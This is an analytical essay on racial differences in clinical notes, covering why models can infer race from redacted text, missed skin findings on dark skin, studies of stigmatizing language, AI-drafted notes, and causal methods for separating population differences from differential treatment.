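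The remaining explanations concern who visited the patient and how nurses referred to them. A husband who can't leave work or who lives far away will appear less often in the notes. "Family members" may mean that several relatives visited together, which is useful information about the patient's support at home, or that the nurse never learned who the visitors were. Visitor logs would help distinguish these explanations. If Black and White husbands visited equally often, but nurses wrote "husband" for White husbands and "family members" for Black husbands, the wording would be a sign of differential treatment.

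The figures for "father" are less reliable, since 2% probably amounts to fewer than twenty Black women. The word may also come from a family history, such as a father's cancer, instead of a visit.

Descriptions of relatives can also affect a model's prediction of race. In one example, SciBERT classified a patient as Black from a short note that mentioned a visit by the patient's mother, but changed its prediction to White when Adam and colleagues added "Loving and caring, independent with cares". They take this as a sign that the model associated praise of the family with White patients. But "independent with cares" probably means that the mother could look after her baby without help, which is clinical information, so the praise alone may not have caused the change.

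### Skin

The skin words associated with White patients include "reddened", "pale", "rash" and "ecchymotic", which means bruised. Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for these signs to be less common in Black patients, and suggest that nurses may be missing them. Redness, pallor and bruises are harder to see on dark skin, and nurses may also notice a change but describe it in other words.

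Differences in health are unlikely to explain the pattern. Pallor is a sign of anaemia, which affected 22.0% of Black people and 6.1% of White people in a national survey from 2021 to 2023. If "pale" tracked anaemia, it would be associated with Black patients. Redness over bone is often the first sign of a pressure injury, or bedsore. These aren't rarer in Black patients either. In American hospital admissions from 2011 to 2020, Black patients had 49% higher odds of a recorded pressure injury than White patients, after adjustment for age, sex, insurance and other illnesses (Sodoma, Shain and colleagues, 2024, *Outcomes of Pressure Ulcer Injuries Classified by Race*).

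There is good evidence that skin tone affects how visible skin findings are. *Skin Assessment Strategies for Identification of Pressure Injuries in Dark-Skin-Tone Patients* (Mbuzi, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 61 people in which heat measurements showed similar patterns across skin tones, but redness was much less visible on darker skin.

*Skin Pigmentation Impacts the Clinical Diagnosis of Wound Infection* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' records of 350 chronic wounds with laboratory measurements of bacteria. The amount of bacteria was similar across skin tones, but clinicians recorded redness in 13.4% of wounds on light skin, 7.2% on medium skin and 2.3% on dark skin. The darkest group had only 43 patients, so 2.3% is a single wound. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

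The clinicians also recorded delayed healing least often in the darkest group, at 37.2%, compared with 67.5% in the middle group and 50.4% in the lightest. Skin colour shouldn't hide slow healing, so the low rate in the darkest group could point to less careful assessment. But the result is hard to interpret because the middle group had the highest rate and the groups had different kinds of wounds.

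Poor visibility can cause missed care, so the two explanations are compatible. If nurses rely on redness, they will find pressure injuries later in Black patients, when more of the injuries have become severe. *Racial Disparities and Pressure Injuries Among Hospitalized Patients* (2023) reports this pattern among 17,781 patients in New Jersey. Black patients had a smaller proportion of stage 1 injuries, where the skin is still intact, and a larger proportion of stage 4 injuries, the deepest kind, than all other patients. *Nursing Research Study Evaluates Impact of Skin Tone on Pressure Injury Outcomes* (2025), from the American hospital operator Ascension, reports a similar result for skin tone itself. Among 55,658 patients, those with medium-dark skin had up to four times the risk of a more severe injury than those with light-medium skin.

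Late detection is only one possible cause. More of the Black patients in New Jersey came to hospital because of a pressure injury, and more lived in poorer areas, so many of the injuries probably developed before a hospital nurse could record anything. Mbuzi and colleagues describe more direct evidence of late detection, from a critical care project that introduced a sensor for moisture beneath the skin. Before the change, 8 of 90 patients developed a pressure injury in the hospital, and all 8 were African American. Afterwards, none of 50 did. This was a small before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that nurses had been missing damage they could have found.

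The charting software may also lack the right words for skin findings. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2022) describes a hospital that added terms to its skin charting. Nurses used "painful" and "purple" the most of the new terms. Inflammation on dark skin can look violet or deep purple, so an auditor should check whether such words are more common in Black patients' notes before concluding that nurses overlooked the inflammation.

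A clinical model can underestimate the risk of pressure damage in patients with dark skin if it treats the absence of "reddened" in a note as the same evidence against damage for everyone. Suppose 10% of patients with light skin and 10% of those with dark skin have early pressure damage. Nurses write "reddened" for 60% of the affected patients with light skin and 20% of those with dark skin, and never write it for healthy patients. Among patients without the word in their notes, 4.3% of those with light skin and 8.2% of those with dark skin have damage.

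### A birthmark in newborn notes

"Mongolian" had the largest coefficient in Boston. It refers to the "Mongolian spot", a blue-grey birthmark usually found on the lower back. According to *Atypical localized Mongolian spots in dark pigmented skin*, it occurs in over 90% of African American and Asian newborns and under 10% of Europeans. In *Reimagining the Terms Mongolian Spot and Sign*, Yale, Tekiner and Yale (2021) recommend the name "congenital dermal melanocytosis" instead, because the older term stigmatizes an ethnic group.

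The word is on the list because the study included newborns, who made up 20% of the Boston patients and 13% of those in New York. It would probably be little help in predicting adults' race. The birthmark is harmless, but recording it has a clinical purpose, since a doctor could later mistake it for a bruise and suspect abuse. Updating the term would not remove the racial information, because a model could learn the same association from "melanocytosis".

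### Religion, language and place

Words about religion and language are nearly explicit references to a patient's background. "Baptist" was the strongest predictor of a Black patient in New York, and "bible" was also a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.16. Like "kosher", these words mostly reflect who lives near the hospital, so their link with race could weaken or reverse elsewhere.

The words may still matter for care. The kitchen uses "kosher" to know what a patient can eat, and staff may use "Russian" to decide which interpreter to call. The words are much less useful for predicting whether a patient will survive, so a developer could remove them from a survival model with little clinical loss and leave them in the record for staff.

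Place names are harder to remove cleanly. The New York researchers' deletion list included "jamaica", which is both a country and a neighbourhood in Queens, and "valley" and "regional", which are ordinary words that also appear in hospital names. Even without place names, the notes contain clues about how patients reached the hospital. "Er", for emergency room, was associated with Black patients in New York, while "osh", a common abbreviation for "outside hospital", was associated with White patients in Boston. A transfer from another hospital may mean a patient needs specialist treatment, but it also depends on where the patient first sought care and whether the doctors there arranged the move.

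## Do descriptions of behaviour reflect the patient or the writer?

No test can confirm that a patient was "difficult". Whether a note uses the word depends on what the patient did, what the writer thought of it and how the writer chose to put it. Adam and colleagues found that "difficult" predicted that a patient was Black in their Boston data, where it appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. "Demanding" also predicted this in their New York data, where it appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. They then counted the phrases each word appeared in.

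| Phrase | Hospital | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| difficult stick | Boston | 2.40% | 1.09% |
| difficult to understand | Boston | 4.06% | 3.19% |
| difficult to arouse | Boston | 1.91% | 1.92% |
| very difficult | Boston | 4.94% | 3.87% |
| very difficult to | Boston | 3.28% | 2.27% |
| very demanding | New York | 0.24% | 0.07% |

"Difficult stick" describes a patient's veins, and it has the widest relative gap of the "difficult" phrases. Sickle cell disease and dialysis can leave veins hard to use, so much of that gap may be clinical.

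Adam and colleagues are more concerned about "very difficult" and "very demanding", which may be judgements of the person. But the count for "very difficult" includes every patient whose notes contain "very difficult to". Subtracting one row from the other leaves 1.66% of Black patients and 1.60% of White patients whose notes contain "very difficult" but never "very difficult to". Almost all of the difference between Black and White patients in "very difficult" therefore comes from the longer phrase, which often introduces a task, such as understanding the patient's speech. It can also introduce a judgement ("very difficult to please"), so we'd need to read the rest of the sentence to tell which it is.

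"Very demanding" is harder to read as a clinical finding. But 0.24% of the Black patients in New York is only about 14 people, and the counts aren't adjusted for pain, confusion or length of stay.

### From word lists to classifiers

Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or disparages the patient. Park, Saha and colleagues read 600 notes by 138 physicians for *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (2021). They found five ways of expressing negative feelings about patients, including disapproval, discrediting and stereotyping, and six ways of expressing positive feelings, such as compliments. Researchers can read hundreds of notes themselves, but they need software for larger studies.

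The simplest software for detecting stigmatizing language searches for words on a list. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) took its list from published guidance on diabetes, addiction and pain. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for nine terms that are nearly always negative, such as "belligerent" and "combative". Researchers don't agree on what belongs on such a list. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined four published lists into 321 terms, of which only 45 were on two or more lists. Only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" were on all four.

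Even these three need context, because a "non-compliant balloon" is a medical device and a "non-adherent bandage" doesn't stick to the wound. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues give both examples in *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022). They chose 15 descriptors and labelled 6,818 sentences containing them as negative, positive or out of context. They then trained a classifier on two-thirds of the sentences and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.935 out of 1.

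In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) looked for language that casts doubt on what patients say. "He insists he has stopped drinking" counted, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" did not. The second sentence may portray the patient as demanding, but it doesn't question his honesty. Their classifier, a language model trained on labelled excerpts, was right 92% of the time.

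A word that is routine in one specialty can be a criticism in another, so a classifier that detects biased language in one hospital's notes can fail on another's. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on notes about childbirth from Mount Sinai in New York. Its F1 was 0.96 on other notes from the same source, but below 0.70 on discharge summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

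Beach and colleagues argue that their classifier's errors are unlikely to differ by race, and so would tend to make a racial gap look smaller than it is. This is reasonable for random errors. But a word's neutral uses can also be more common for one group, as with "difficult stick", and a list that counted them as judgements would exaggerate the bias.

### How much the wording differs by race

Three more studies use other measures. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) counted verbs and phrases that attribute information to the patient, such as "claims", "denies" and "reports". *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify sentences about patients admitted to give birth. *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for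 Diverse Patients With Diabetes* (Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2024) scored the general tone of notes with ready-made dictionaries of emotional words.

| Study | Notes | Language | Adjusted result for Black patients, compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113, Chicago | Negative descriptors | 2.54 times the odds |
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million, mid-Atlantic | Undermines credibility | 1.29 times the odds |
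| Lee and colleagues | 54,936, Northeast | Attributes or doubts | 1.21 times the odds |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | 206,248, Northeast | Any stigmatizing category | 1.16 times the odds |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651, one academic hospital | Listed words | 0.67 percentage points more notes |
| Bilotta and colleagues | 12,905, South | Emotional tone | More negative on two measures, no difference on seven |
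| Gogia and colleagues | 15.0 million, New York | Nine hostile terms | Less common |

The highest figure, from Sun and colleagues, is not directly comparable with the others. They modelled an individual baseline for each patient, which tends to produce larger odds ratios than the population averages that Beach and colleagues estimated. Sun and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, insurance, marital status, language, other illnesses and whether the patient was in a clinic, a ward or the emergency department. They worried that delirium, addiction or mental illness might itself attract negative descriptions, but excluding patients with these conditions raised the odds ratio slightly, to 2.88.

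The language that Beach and colleagues studied appeared in only 0.82% of all notes, with rates of about 1.1% in notes on Black patients and 0.7% in notes on White patients. In a hospital where 10% of patients are Black and the rest are White, finding such a term in a note would raise the probability that the patient is Black from 10% to only about 14%. These terms can't explain much of a model's ability to infer race, but they could still affect a model that learns from decisions about whom to believe.

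Lee and colleagues found the terms they searched for in 71% of notes, largely because "denies" and "reports" are standard in medical notes. "The patient reports numbness" may express doubt or just record where the information came from. To check for general differences in writing, they counted words such as "a" and "the" and found no difference by race. This makes it unlikely that their result is an artifact of the word counts. But doctors may also write "reports" more often when they have no earlier records to consult, and the availability of records could differ by race even if trust does not.

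A disparaging word in a patient's notes can be copied into later ones and affect treatment. Sun and colleagues cite research in which staff had typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. They also describe an experiment in which medical staff planned less aggressive pain treatment after reading an invented note with stigmatizing language. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that such language also skews the decisions of language models.

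### Results that cut the other way

Beach and colleagues found that every group of credibility-undermining terms was more common in notes on Black patients, except terms such as "drug seeking" and "narcotic seeking", which were less common than in other patients' notes. They suspect that clinicians avoid these terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype. That is possible, but they have no direct evidence for it. The comparison also adjusts for diagnosed substance use disorder, which applied to 16.6% of the notes on Black patients and 9.3% of those on White patients, so the raw counts might look different.

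Compared with notes on White patients, notes on Asian patients had lower odds of undermining the patient's credibility (odds ratio 0.85) and higher odds of supporting it (1.30), for example by calling the patient a "good historian", meaning someone who gives a clear account of their illness. Notes on Hispanic patients showed no overall difference from those on White patients.

Gogia and colleagues report the clearest contrary result, from New York's public hospitals. At least one of nine hostile terms appeared in the records of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment, the odds were 1.5 times as high for White patients and 1.2 times as high for Black patients as for Hispanic patients. Homelessness and addiction mattered more than race. About 15% of patients affected by either had at least one of the terms in their records. The study shows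 that the racial pattern depends on the hospital and the words. It doesn't contradict the findings on credibility, because the nine terms mostly describe confrontation and don't include "noncompliant" or "poor historian".

In the diabetes notes, Bilotta and colleagues found more negative adjectives and more "fear and disgust" words for Black patients than for White patients. They found no difference between the two groups in positive adjectives, in joy, trust, respect, politics or well-being words, or in the length of the notes. Notes on Hispanic patients had fewer positive adjectives, trust verbs and joy words than notes on White patients, but only the difference in joy words remained significant under a stricter statistical test. The dictionary's "fear and disgust" words include "abnormal", "attack" and "distress", all ordinary terms in a medical history. Because the study adjusted only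 for age, more complications among Black patients could produce the same result.

Black patients' birth notes contained more stigmatizing language than White patients' notes, but also more positive language. Stigmatizing language appeared in the records of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients. Positive language appeared in the records of 64.9% of Black patients and 58.6% of White patients. Most of the extra positive language described patients' preferences or choices, as in "declines epidural at this time". Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be overcompensating for bias, but acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of this in healthcare.

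A simpler explanation is that Black patients had longer records. As with the mentions of husbands in Boston, this would matter because the study recorded only whether each kind of language appeared at least once, which is more likely in a longer record. After adjustment for demographics and details of the birth, the odds ratios were similar, at 1.16 for stigmatizing language and 1.20 for positive language. Splitting patients by length of stay made little difference, but length of stay only roughly controls for the amount of text. Race was also missing for 45% of the patients, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

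### What does adjustment leave unexplained?

Beach and colleagues adjusted in two steps, which helps show what explains the gap. They first added age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, then substance use disorder, severe mental illness, type of clinician and department. The table gives the odds for Black patients relative to White patients.

| Language | Unadjusted | First step | Second step |
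|---|---|---|---|
| Any that undermines credibility | 1.55 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| Questions sincerity ("claims", "insists") | 1.65 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Questions competence ("poor historian") | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.50 |

Most of the gap in language about sincerity disappears, so it had much to do with who the patients were and where they received care. The gap in language about competence grows at the first step, probably because the White patients were older, and older patients are more likely to have trouble giving a history. Comparing patients of similar age therefore shows a larger difference. But Beach and colleagues point out that "poor historian" may also describe a clinician who failed to take a good history.

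An unmeasured factor could account for part of the remaining 1.29. Suppose that severe pain affects 20% of Black patients and 10% of White patients, and triples the chance that a note will undermine the patient's credibility. Pain alone would then produce a ratio of:

(1 + 0.2 × 2) / (1 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.4 / 1.2 ≈ 1.17

Adjusting for it would lower 1.29 to about 1.10. Removing the rest would take another factor of this kind, so I think illness could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it.

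Adjustment can also remove too much. If clinicians are quicker to diagnose addiction in Black patients, holding that diagnosis constant hides part of the difference in treatment. Sun and colleagues published unadjusted results because insurance and illness can themselves result from inequality.

Differences between writers are another possible explanation, because Black and White patients may see different clinicians. Lee and colleagues allowed for differences between clinicians and between hospitals, and still found odds of 1.21. Himmelstein and colleagues found that almost none of the variation in stigmatizing language was between clinicians, so a few clinicians can't account for it. Bilotta and colleagues found the opposite for tone, with about 41% of the variation in negative adjectives between physicians and only 7% between patients. The two results are compatible, because a doctor's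 templates and habits affect the tone of every note, whereas a listed term such as "belligerent" appears too rarely to show much about any one writer.

None of these studies had an independent record of what the patients did, so they have the same problem as counts of diagnoses. Suppose that 12% of Black patients and 8% of White patients miss doses, and staff call half of those patients in each group "noncompliant". The word will appear in the notes of 6% of Black patients and 4% of White patients. The result is the same if 10% of each group miss doses but staff use the word for 60% of the Black patients who miss them and 40% of the White patients who do. Pharmacy records could be used to tell the two cases apart. Even in the first case, staff who use the word may be blaming patients for something they can't control. Sun and colleagues note that racial differences in following treatment often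 reflect financial hardship or distrust of medicine.

Illness and wording are also hard to separate in studies of outcomes. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* found that patients with stigmatizing language in their notes had 23–60% higher odds of outcomes such as heavy bleeding after birth. Hostile wording may have led to worse care, but complications also lead to more disagreements and more notes in which to describe them.

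I think these descriptions reflect both the patient and the writer. The evidence that the writer contributes is strongest for language about credibility, where a gap remains in very large samples after several adjustments. It is weakest for single words such as "difficult", because they have many innocent uses.

### When software writes the first draft

Ambient AI tools now record conversations between patients and clinicians and draft notes, which the clinicians then edit. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the final versions at outpatient clinics in Irvine, California. It found at least one of 251 listed terms in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Editing removed 4,014 mentions of these terms and added 7,253.

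They conclude that editing by clinicians can be a net source of stigmatizing language. The totals support this only if one accepts the list of words counted as stigmatizing. "Control" made up about a third of all mentions in the drafts, and in a clinic it often refers to blood pressure or blood sugar. "States" and "apparently" account for about three-quarters of the net increase. "Apparently" can cast doubt on a patient's account, but "states" is a conventional way to record what a patient says.

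Clinicians added "refused", which appeared 167 times in the final notes but was too rare to be among the 30 most common terms in the drafts. They also added "poor historian", "adamant" and "unreliable", though only 11 to 13 times each. They sometimes deleted "drunk", "unpleasant" and "demanding", although the count for "demanding" would also include descriptions of a demanding job.

The comparison did not break the results down by race, so it can't show whether clinicians edit notes on Black and White patients differently. Hospitals that keep both the draft and the final note could test this. Both describe the same visit, so a racial difference in the words clinicians add would be harder to attribute to what patients said. However, clinicians may also add things they saw or read elsewhere in the record.

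## How can population differences be told apart from differential treatment?

In *Half the picture*, Penn and Newman-Griffis (2022) compared word frequencies in a large and varied collection of notes on Black and White patients. They found significant differences in negative emotional tone and in language that implies social dominance. Notes on Black patients were also less likely to mention opioids. They concluded that word frequencies can show racial differences in documentation but not their causes. Possible causes include clinician bias and the software, which counted some ordinary medical vocabulary as emotional.

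The opioid result has several possible explanations. The patients may have been in less pain, their doctors may have prescribed something else, or they may have received opioids that nobody mentioned in the notes. Some may have had trouble getting the drug outside the hospital. The Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment* cites a study in which only one in four pharmacies in mostly non-White neighbourhoods had adequate opioid supplies, compared with 72% in mostly White ones. Matching patients on age, gender and diagnosis would not show which explanation is right, because two patients with the same diagnosis can be in different amounts of pain and live near different pharmacies.

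Clinicians' opinions don't settle the question either. Bilotta and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly a racial difference in each type of word would indicate bias. Negative adjectives scored 8.63 on average, but the survey's examples included "unkind" and "stupid", which few clinicians would put in a medical record. We can therefore learn little from the ratings about the words the software counted.

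### The paths from race to a word

Race affects where people live, what they earn and what care they have had. These things affect their health, and nurses record the resulting illnesses. Where people live and how they pay for care also affect which hospital, ward and clinician they get, and templates and writing habits vary between them. Both paths lead to population differences in the notes, which would exist even if every clinician treated and described similar patients alike. Differential treatment occurs when a clinician examines, treats or describes a patient differently because of the patient's perceived race.

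Researchers usually try to isolate differential treatment by regression adjustment, which in effect compares patients who are alike in other recorded ways. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) gives the standard rule of adjusting for confounders but generally not for mediators or colliders.

A confounder typically causes both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose we want to know whether nurses write "husband" less often when they see that a patient is Black. The ward can confound this comparison even though it doesn't cause a patient's race, because race is related to which ward patients are on and the ward affects what nurses write. If Black patients are more often on wards where notes are short, a comparison across the whole hospital will make a difference between wards look like a difference in how nurses treat Black patients.

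A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. If nurses talk less to Black patients' visitors, they will learn less often that a visitor is the patient's husband. Whether the nurse learned this is a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect we are trying to measure.

A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Admission to intensive care depends on how ill patients are and, if doctors are biased, on their race. Suppose that half the patients of each race are severely ill and half moderately ill. Doctors admit everyone who is severely ill, half of the moderately ill White patients and none of the moderately ill Black patients. All the admitted Black patients are then severely ill, compared with two-thirds of the admitted White patients. Race and severity were unrelated before admission, but they are related in the intensive care notes. A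 study of only those notes has adjusted for a collider, perhaps unintentionally.

The same variable can be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another. Illness is a confounder if we ask whether nurses describe equally ill patients differently, but a mediator if we ask how race affects the notes overall. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* makes a similar point about socioeconomic position, which may confound the effect of race when measured at birth but is partly a result of race by adulthood. Adjusting for adult income can therefore remove some of race's effect, a mistake known as overcontrol.

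### How much of the "husband" gap comes from marriage?

A method named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa splits a gap between two groups into two parts:

gap = (difference in composition × average rate) + (difference in rates × average composition)

Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Suppose that 50% of all the White women and 30% of all the Black women were married, and that only married women's notes use the word. It will then appear in the notes of 32% of White women and 15% of Black women, a gap of 17 percentage points:

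from marriage: (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.64 + 0.50)/2 = 0.20 × 0.57 = 0.114

from mention rates: (0.64 − 0.50) × (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.14 × 0.40 = 0.056

Marriage accounts for 11.4 points and mention rates for 5.6.

The 5.6 points are the part of the gap that marriage doesn't explain, but they aren't necessarily bias. Suppose that 80% of the White husbands and 62.5% of the Black husbands visited or phoned, perhaps because more of the Black husbands couldn't leave work. Suppose also that nurses wrote "husband" for 80% of the women whose husbands had been in touch, whatever their race. Nurses would then have written "husband" for exactly 64% of the married White women and 50% of the married Black women. A researcher who knew which husbands had been in touch, and counted that as composition, would attribute all 17 points to composition and none to the nurses.

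The composition part can also contain unequal treatment. This probably matters little for marriage, but if the characteristic were a diagnosis that doctors miss more often in Black patients, the formula would count the resulting gap as composition even though doctors caused it.

The split also depends on an arbitrary choice. Kitagawa's formula uses averages, but many researchers take one group as the reference instead. If we multiply the difference in marriage by the White mention rate, marriage accounts for 12.8 points and mention rates for 4.2. With the Black mention rate, the figures are 10 and 7. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* is more worrying. This 2026 paper warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. An invented hospital shows how:

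| | Intensive care | General ward | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Black patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of White patients | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Black patients with "difficult" in their notes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| White patients with "difficult" in their notes | 15% | 5% | 7% |

The word is 3 points more common for Black patients overall. If we weight the wards by where the White patients are, staff use the word 3 points more often for Black patients, which explains the entire gap. If we weight them by where the Black patients are, staff use it 3 points less often for Black patients, and the difference in wards accounts for 6 points. Averaging the two estimates of how staff treat the groups gives zero, which hides that staff treat them differently on both wards, in opposite directions. Reporting the wards separately would be better.

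When there are many characteristics, researchers can use the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which fits a separate linear regression for each group. The averages of the characteristics then represent composition, and the coefficients represent rates. According to *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), common extensions of this method to more flexible models can attribute a gap to the wrong source.

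Decomposition also serves a different purpose from regression, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* explains. If 40% of the women in each group were married, marriage would still predict the word "husband" very well, but it would explain none of the racial gap.

### Can age and sex explain a model's ability to predict race?

Differences in composition between patient groups can also help a model predict race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers trained models on 99,909 heart ultrasound videos from Stanford. The AUC for identifying Black, White or Asian patients was between 0.71 and 0.74 at Stanford and between 0.63 and 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

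The researchers then built training sets in which race was correlated with sex to varying degrees. In one, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. They did the same with age, split at 65. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how unbalanced the data were. When nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others were women, the model could predict race well by recognising sex.

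This shows that a model can appear to recognise race when it is detecting something else, but not that age and sex explain most of the result in ordinary data, where the imbalance can be small. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men, so knowing only a patient's sex would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of about 0.52. When the researchers balanced the sexes in the training data, the AUC for White patients against all others fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

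Differences in illness may matter more. A logistic regression that used only the patients' other diagnoses distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the video models trained at Cedars-Sinai. For example, high blood pressure and kidney disease were more common among Black patients there, and coronary artery disease was less common. But similar AUCs don't prove that the video models were detecting these illnesses.

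Adam and colleagues checked only one characteristic at a time, so researchers should run a similar test on the redacted notes. They could match Black and White patients on age, marital status, ward and illness together and see how far the AUC falls below 0.83. Any remaining signal would include unmeasured differences between the patients as well as differential treatment.

### When adjusting for a diagnosis hides unequal care

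Diagnoses are among the first things researchers adjust for, but a diagnosis depends on doctors' decisions. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study of patients who left the emergency department with one of several common diagnoses. Black patients had 26% lower odds than White patients of having received the related tests. The researchers think doctors may be overtesting White patients, but may also be missing diagnoses in Black patients.

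Suppose that 400 Black patients and 400 White patients have the same painful disease. Doctors diagnose 200 of the Black patients and 300 of the White patients. They prescribe a painkiller to 80% of patients with a diagnosis and 20% of those without one, regardless of race. Overall, 50% of the Black patients and 65% of the White patients get the painkiller. But if a researcher compares patients with the same diagnosis status, the 15-point gap disappears. The comparison correctly shows that doctors prescribe equally after the diagnosis stage, but it leaves out the unequal treatment that occurred when they made the diagnoses.

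*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) points out that police records cover only people whom officers stopped. If officers need stronger grounds to stop White civilians, the White people in the records will pose a greater threat on average. Comparing the force used on each group will then understate bias against minorities, and may even suggest bias against White people.

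Comparing patients with the same diagnosis can hide unequal treatment if doctors diagnose one group only when the condition is more severe. Suppose doctors diagnose Black patients only when their pain is severe, while half of diagnosed White patients have severe pain and half have moderate pain. Doctors prescribe a painkiller to 90% of White patients with severe pain and 50% of those with moderate pain, an average of 70%. If they also prescribe it to 70% of diagnosed Black patients, the two groups look equally treated, but among patients with severe pain, 70% of Black patients get the drug compared with 90% of White patients.

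Knox and colleagues argue that such records can't reveal the extent of discrimination without further data or strong assumptions that nobody can test. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to bring charges. They define discrimination by the prosecutor as:

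E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

M = 1 means that the police arrested the person. Y(b) is 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person if they saw the person as Black, and 0 otherwise. Y(w) is defined the same way, but with the prosecutor seeing the same person as White. The formula gives the average difference between Y(b) and Y(w) among people who were arrested. Even if the officer discriminated in making the arrest, researchers can still measure discrimination by the prosecutor, because the arrest came before the prosecutor learned the person's race.

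To estimate this from records, researchers need an assumption that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. It states that, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to the decision the prosecutor would make under either racial description. The assumption fails if, for example, the prosecutor saw witness statements that the researcher lacks and that were more often available for White people.

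The assumption is more plausible when researchers have everything the decision-maker saw. They rarely do when they study a nurse's notes, because the nurse also saw and spoke to the patient. They are more likely to when they study a specialist who accepts or rejects referrals using only the record, or a clinical model that processes only notes. But even a specialist or model that treats identical notes identically can pass on earlier bias. If a nurse calls a Black patient "noncompliant" where she would have written "missed two doses" for a White patient, the specialist or model receives different notes for the same behavior.

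### Designs that get closer to the clinician

It is better to compare patients of the same clinician on the same ward. Suppose one doctor uses "noncompliant" in 10% of notes and another in 2%, regardless of the patient's race. If 60% of Black patients and 30% of White patients see the first doctor, the word will appear in 6.8% of notes on Black patients and 4.4% of notes on White patients. A comparison within each doctor's notes would correctly show that neither doctor uses the word more often for one race. However, a larger share of the notes on Black patients would still call them noncompliant, and a model could learn from that.

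Lee and colleagues had notes from 1,249 clinicians, but the median clinician wrote only nine, too few to compare Black and White patients reliably within each clinician's notes. They pooled the notes in a model that gave every clinician a baseline. Because they treated these baselines as random, their estimate can still partly reflect differences between clinicians if those with more Black patients also tend to use more doubting language. A stricter model would use only the differences within each clinician's own notes. Restricting the analysis to intensive care hardly changed the result: the odds of doubting language were 1.22 times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

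A few prolific writers can also distort the results. Bilotta and colleagues found that two of their 283 physicians wrote 16.5% of the notes, so they removed both. Even a perfect comparison within clinicians assumes that each clinician's Black and White patients are alike in every unrecorded way that affects the notes.

Measures of illness that don't depend on the doctor's impression help separate population differences from differential treatment. The National Academies cite studies of patients who had coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. In these studies, neither disease severity nor overtreatment of White patients explained the racial differences in treatment. The studies are stronger evidence than comparisons of patients with the same diagnosis, because angiography shows how badly the arteries have narrowed. But they include only patients whose doctors ordered the X-ray.

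*Physician self-identified race and opioid prescription practices in upper extremity injuries* applied a similar idea to children with injured arms. Across 8,042 emergency visits, Black children's odds of an opioid prescription were 0.90 times White children's after adjustment for the type of fracture and other factors. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 1.03, so the difference was not statistically significant, but a modest gap is still possible. The analysis also adjusted for sedation as a measure of severity. Sedation is a treatment, so if staff sedate Black children less readily than White children with the same injury, this adjustment could hide unequal care.

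An independent measure works only if it is equally accurate for both groups and available for both. The pulse oximeter is not equally accurate because skin colour affects its readings. Unequal testing in the emergency department could make a measure less available for one group.

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected bias shouldn't affect but that other explanations would. Lee and colleagues' count of words such as "a" and "the" is an example, but it can't rule out pain or missing medical records, because either could increase doubting language without changing how often anyone writes "the". For "husband", mentions of daughters might be a useful control. If nurses also mentioned Black women's daughters less often, the cause would more likely be shorter notes or fewer visits than how nurses describe husbands.

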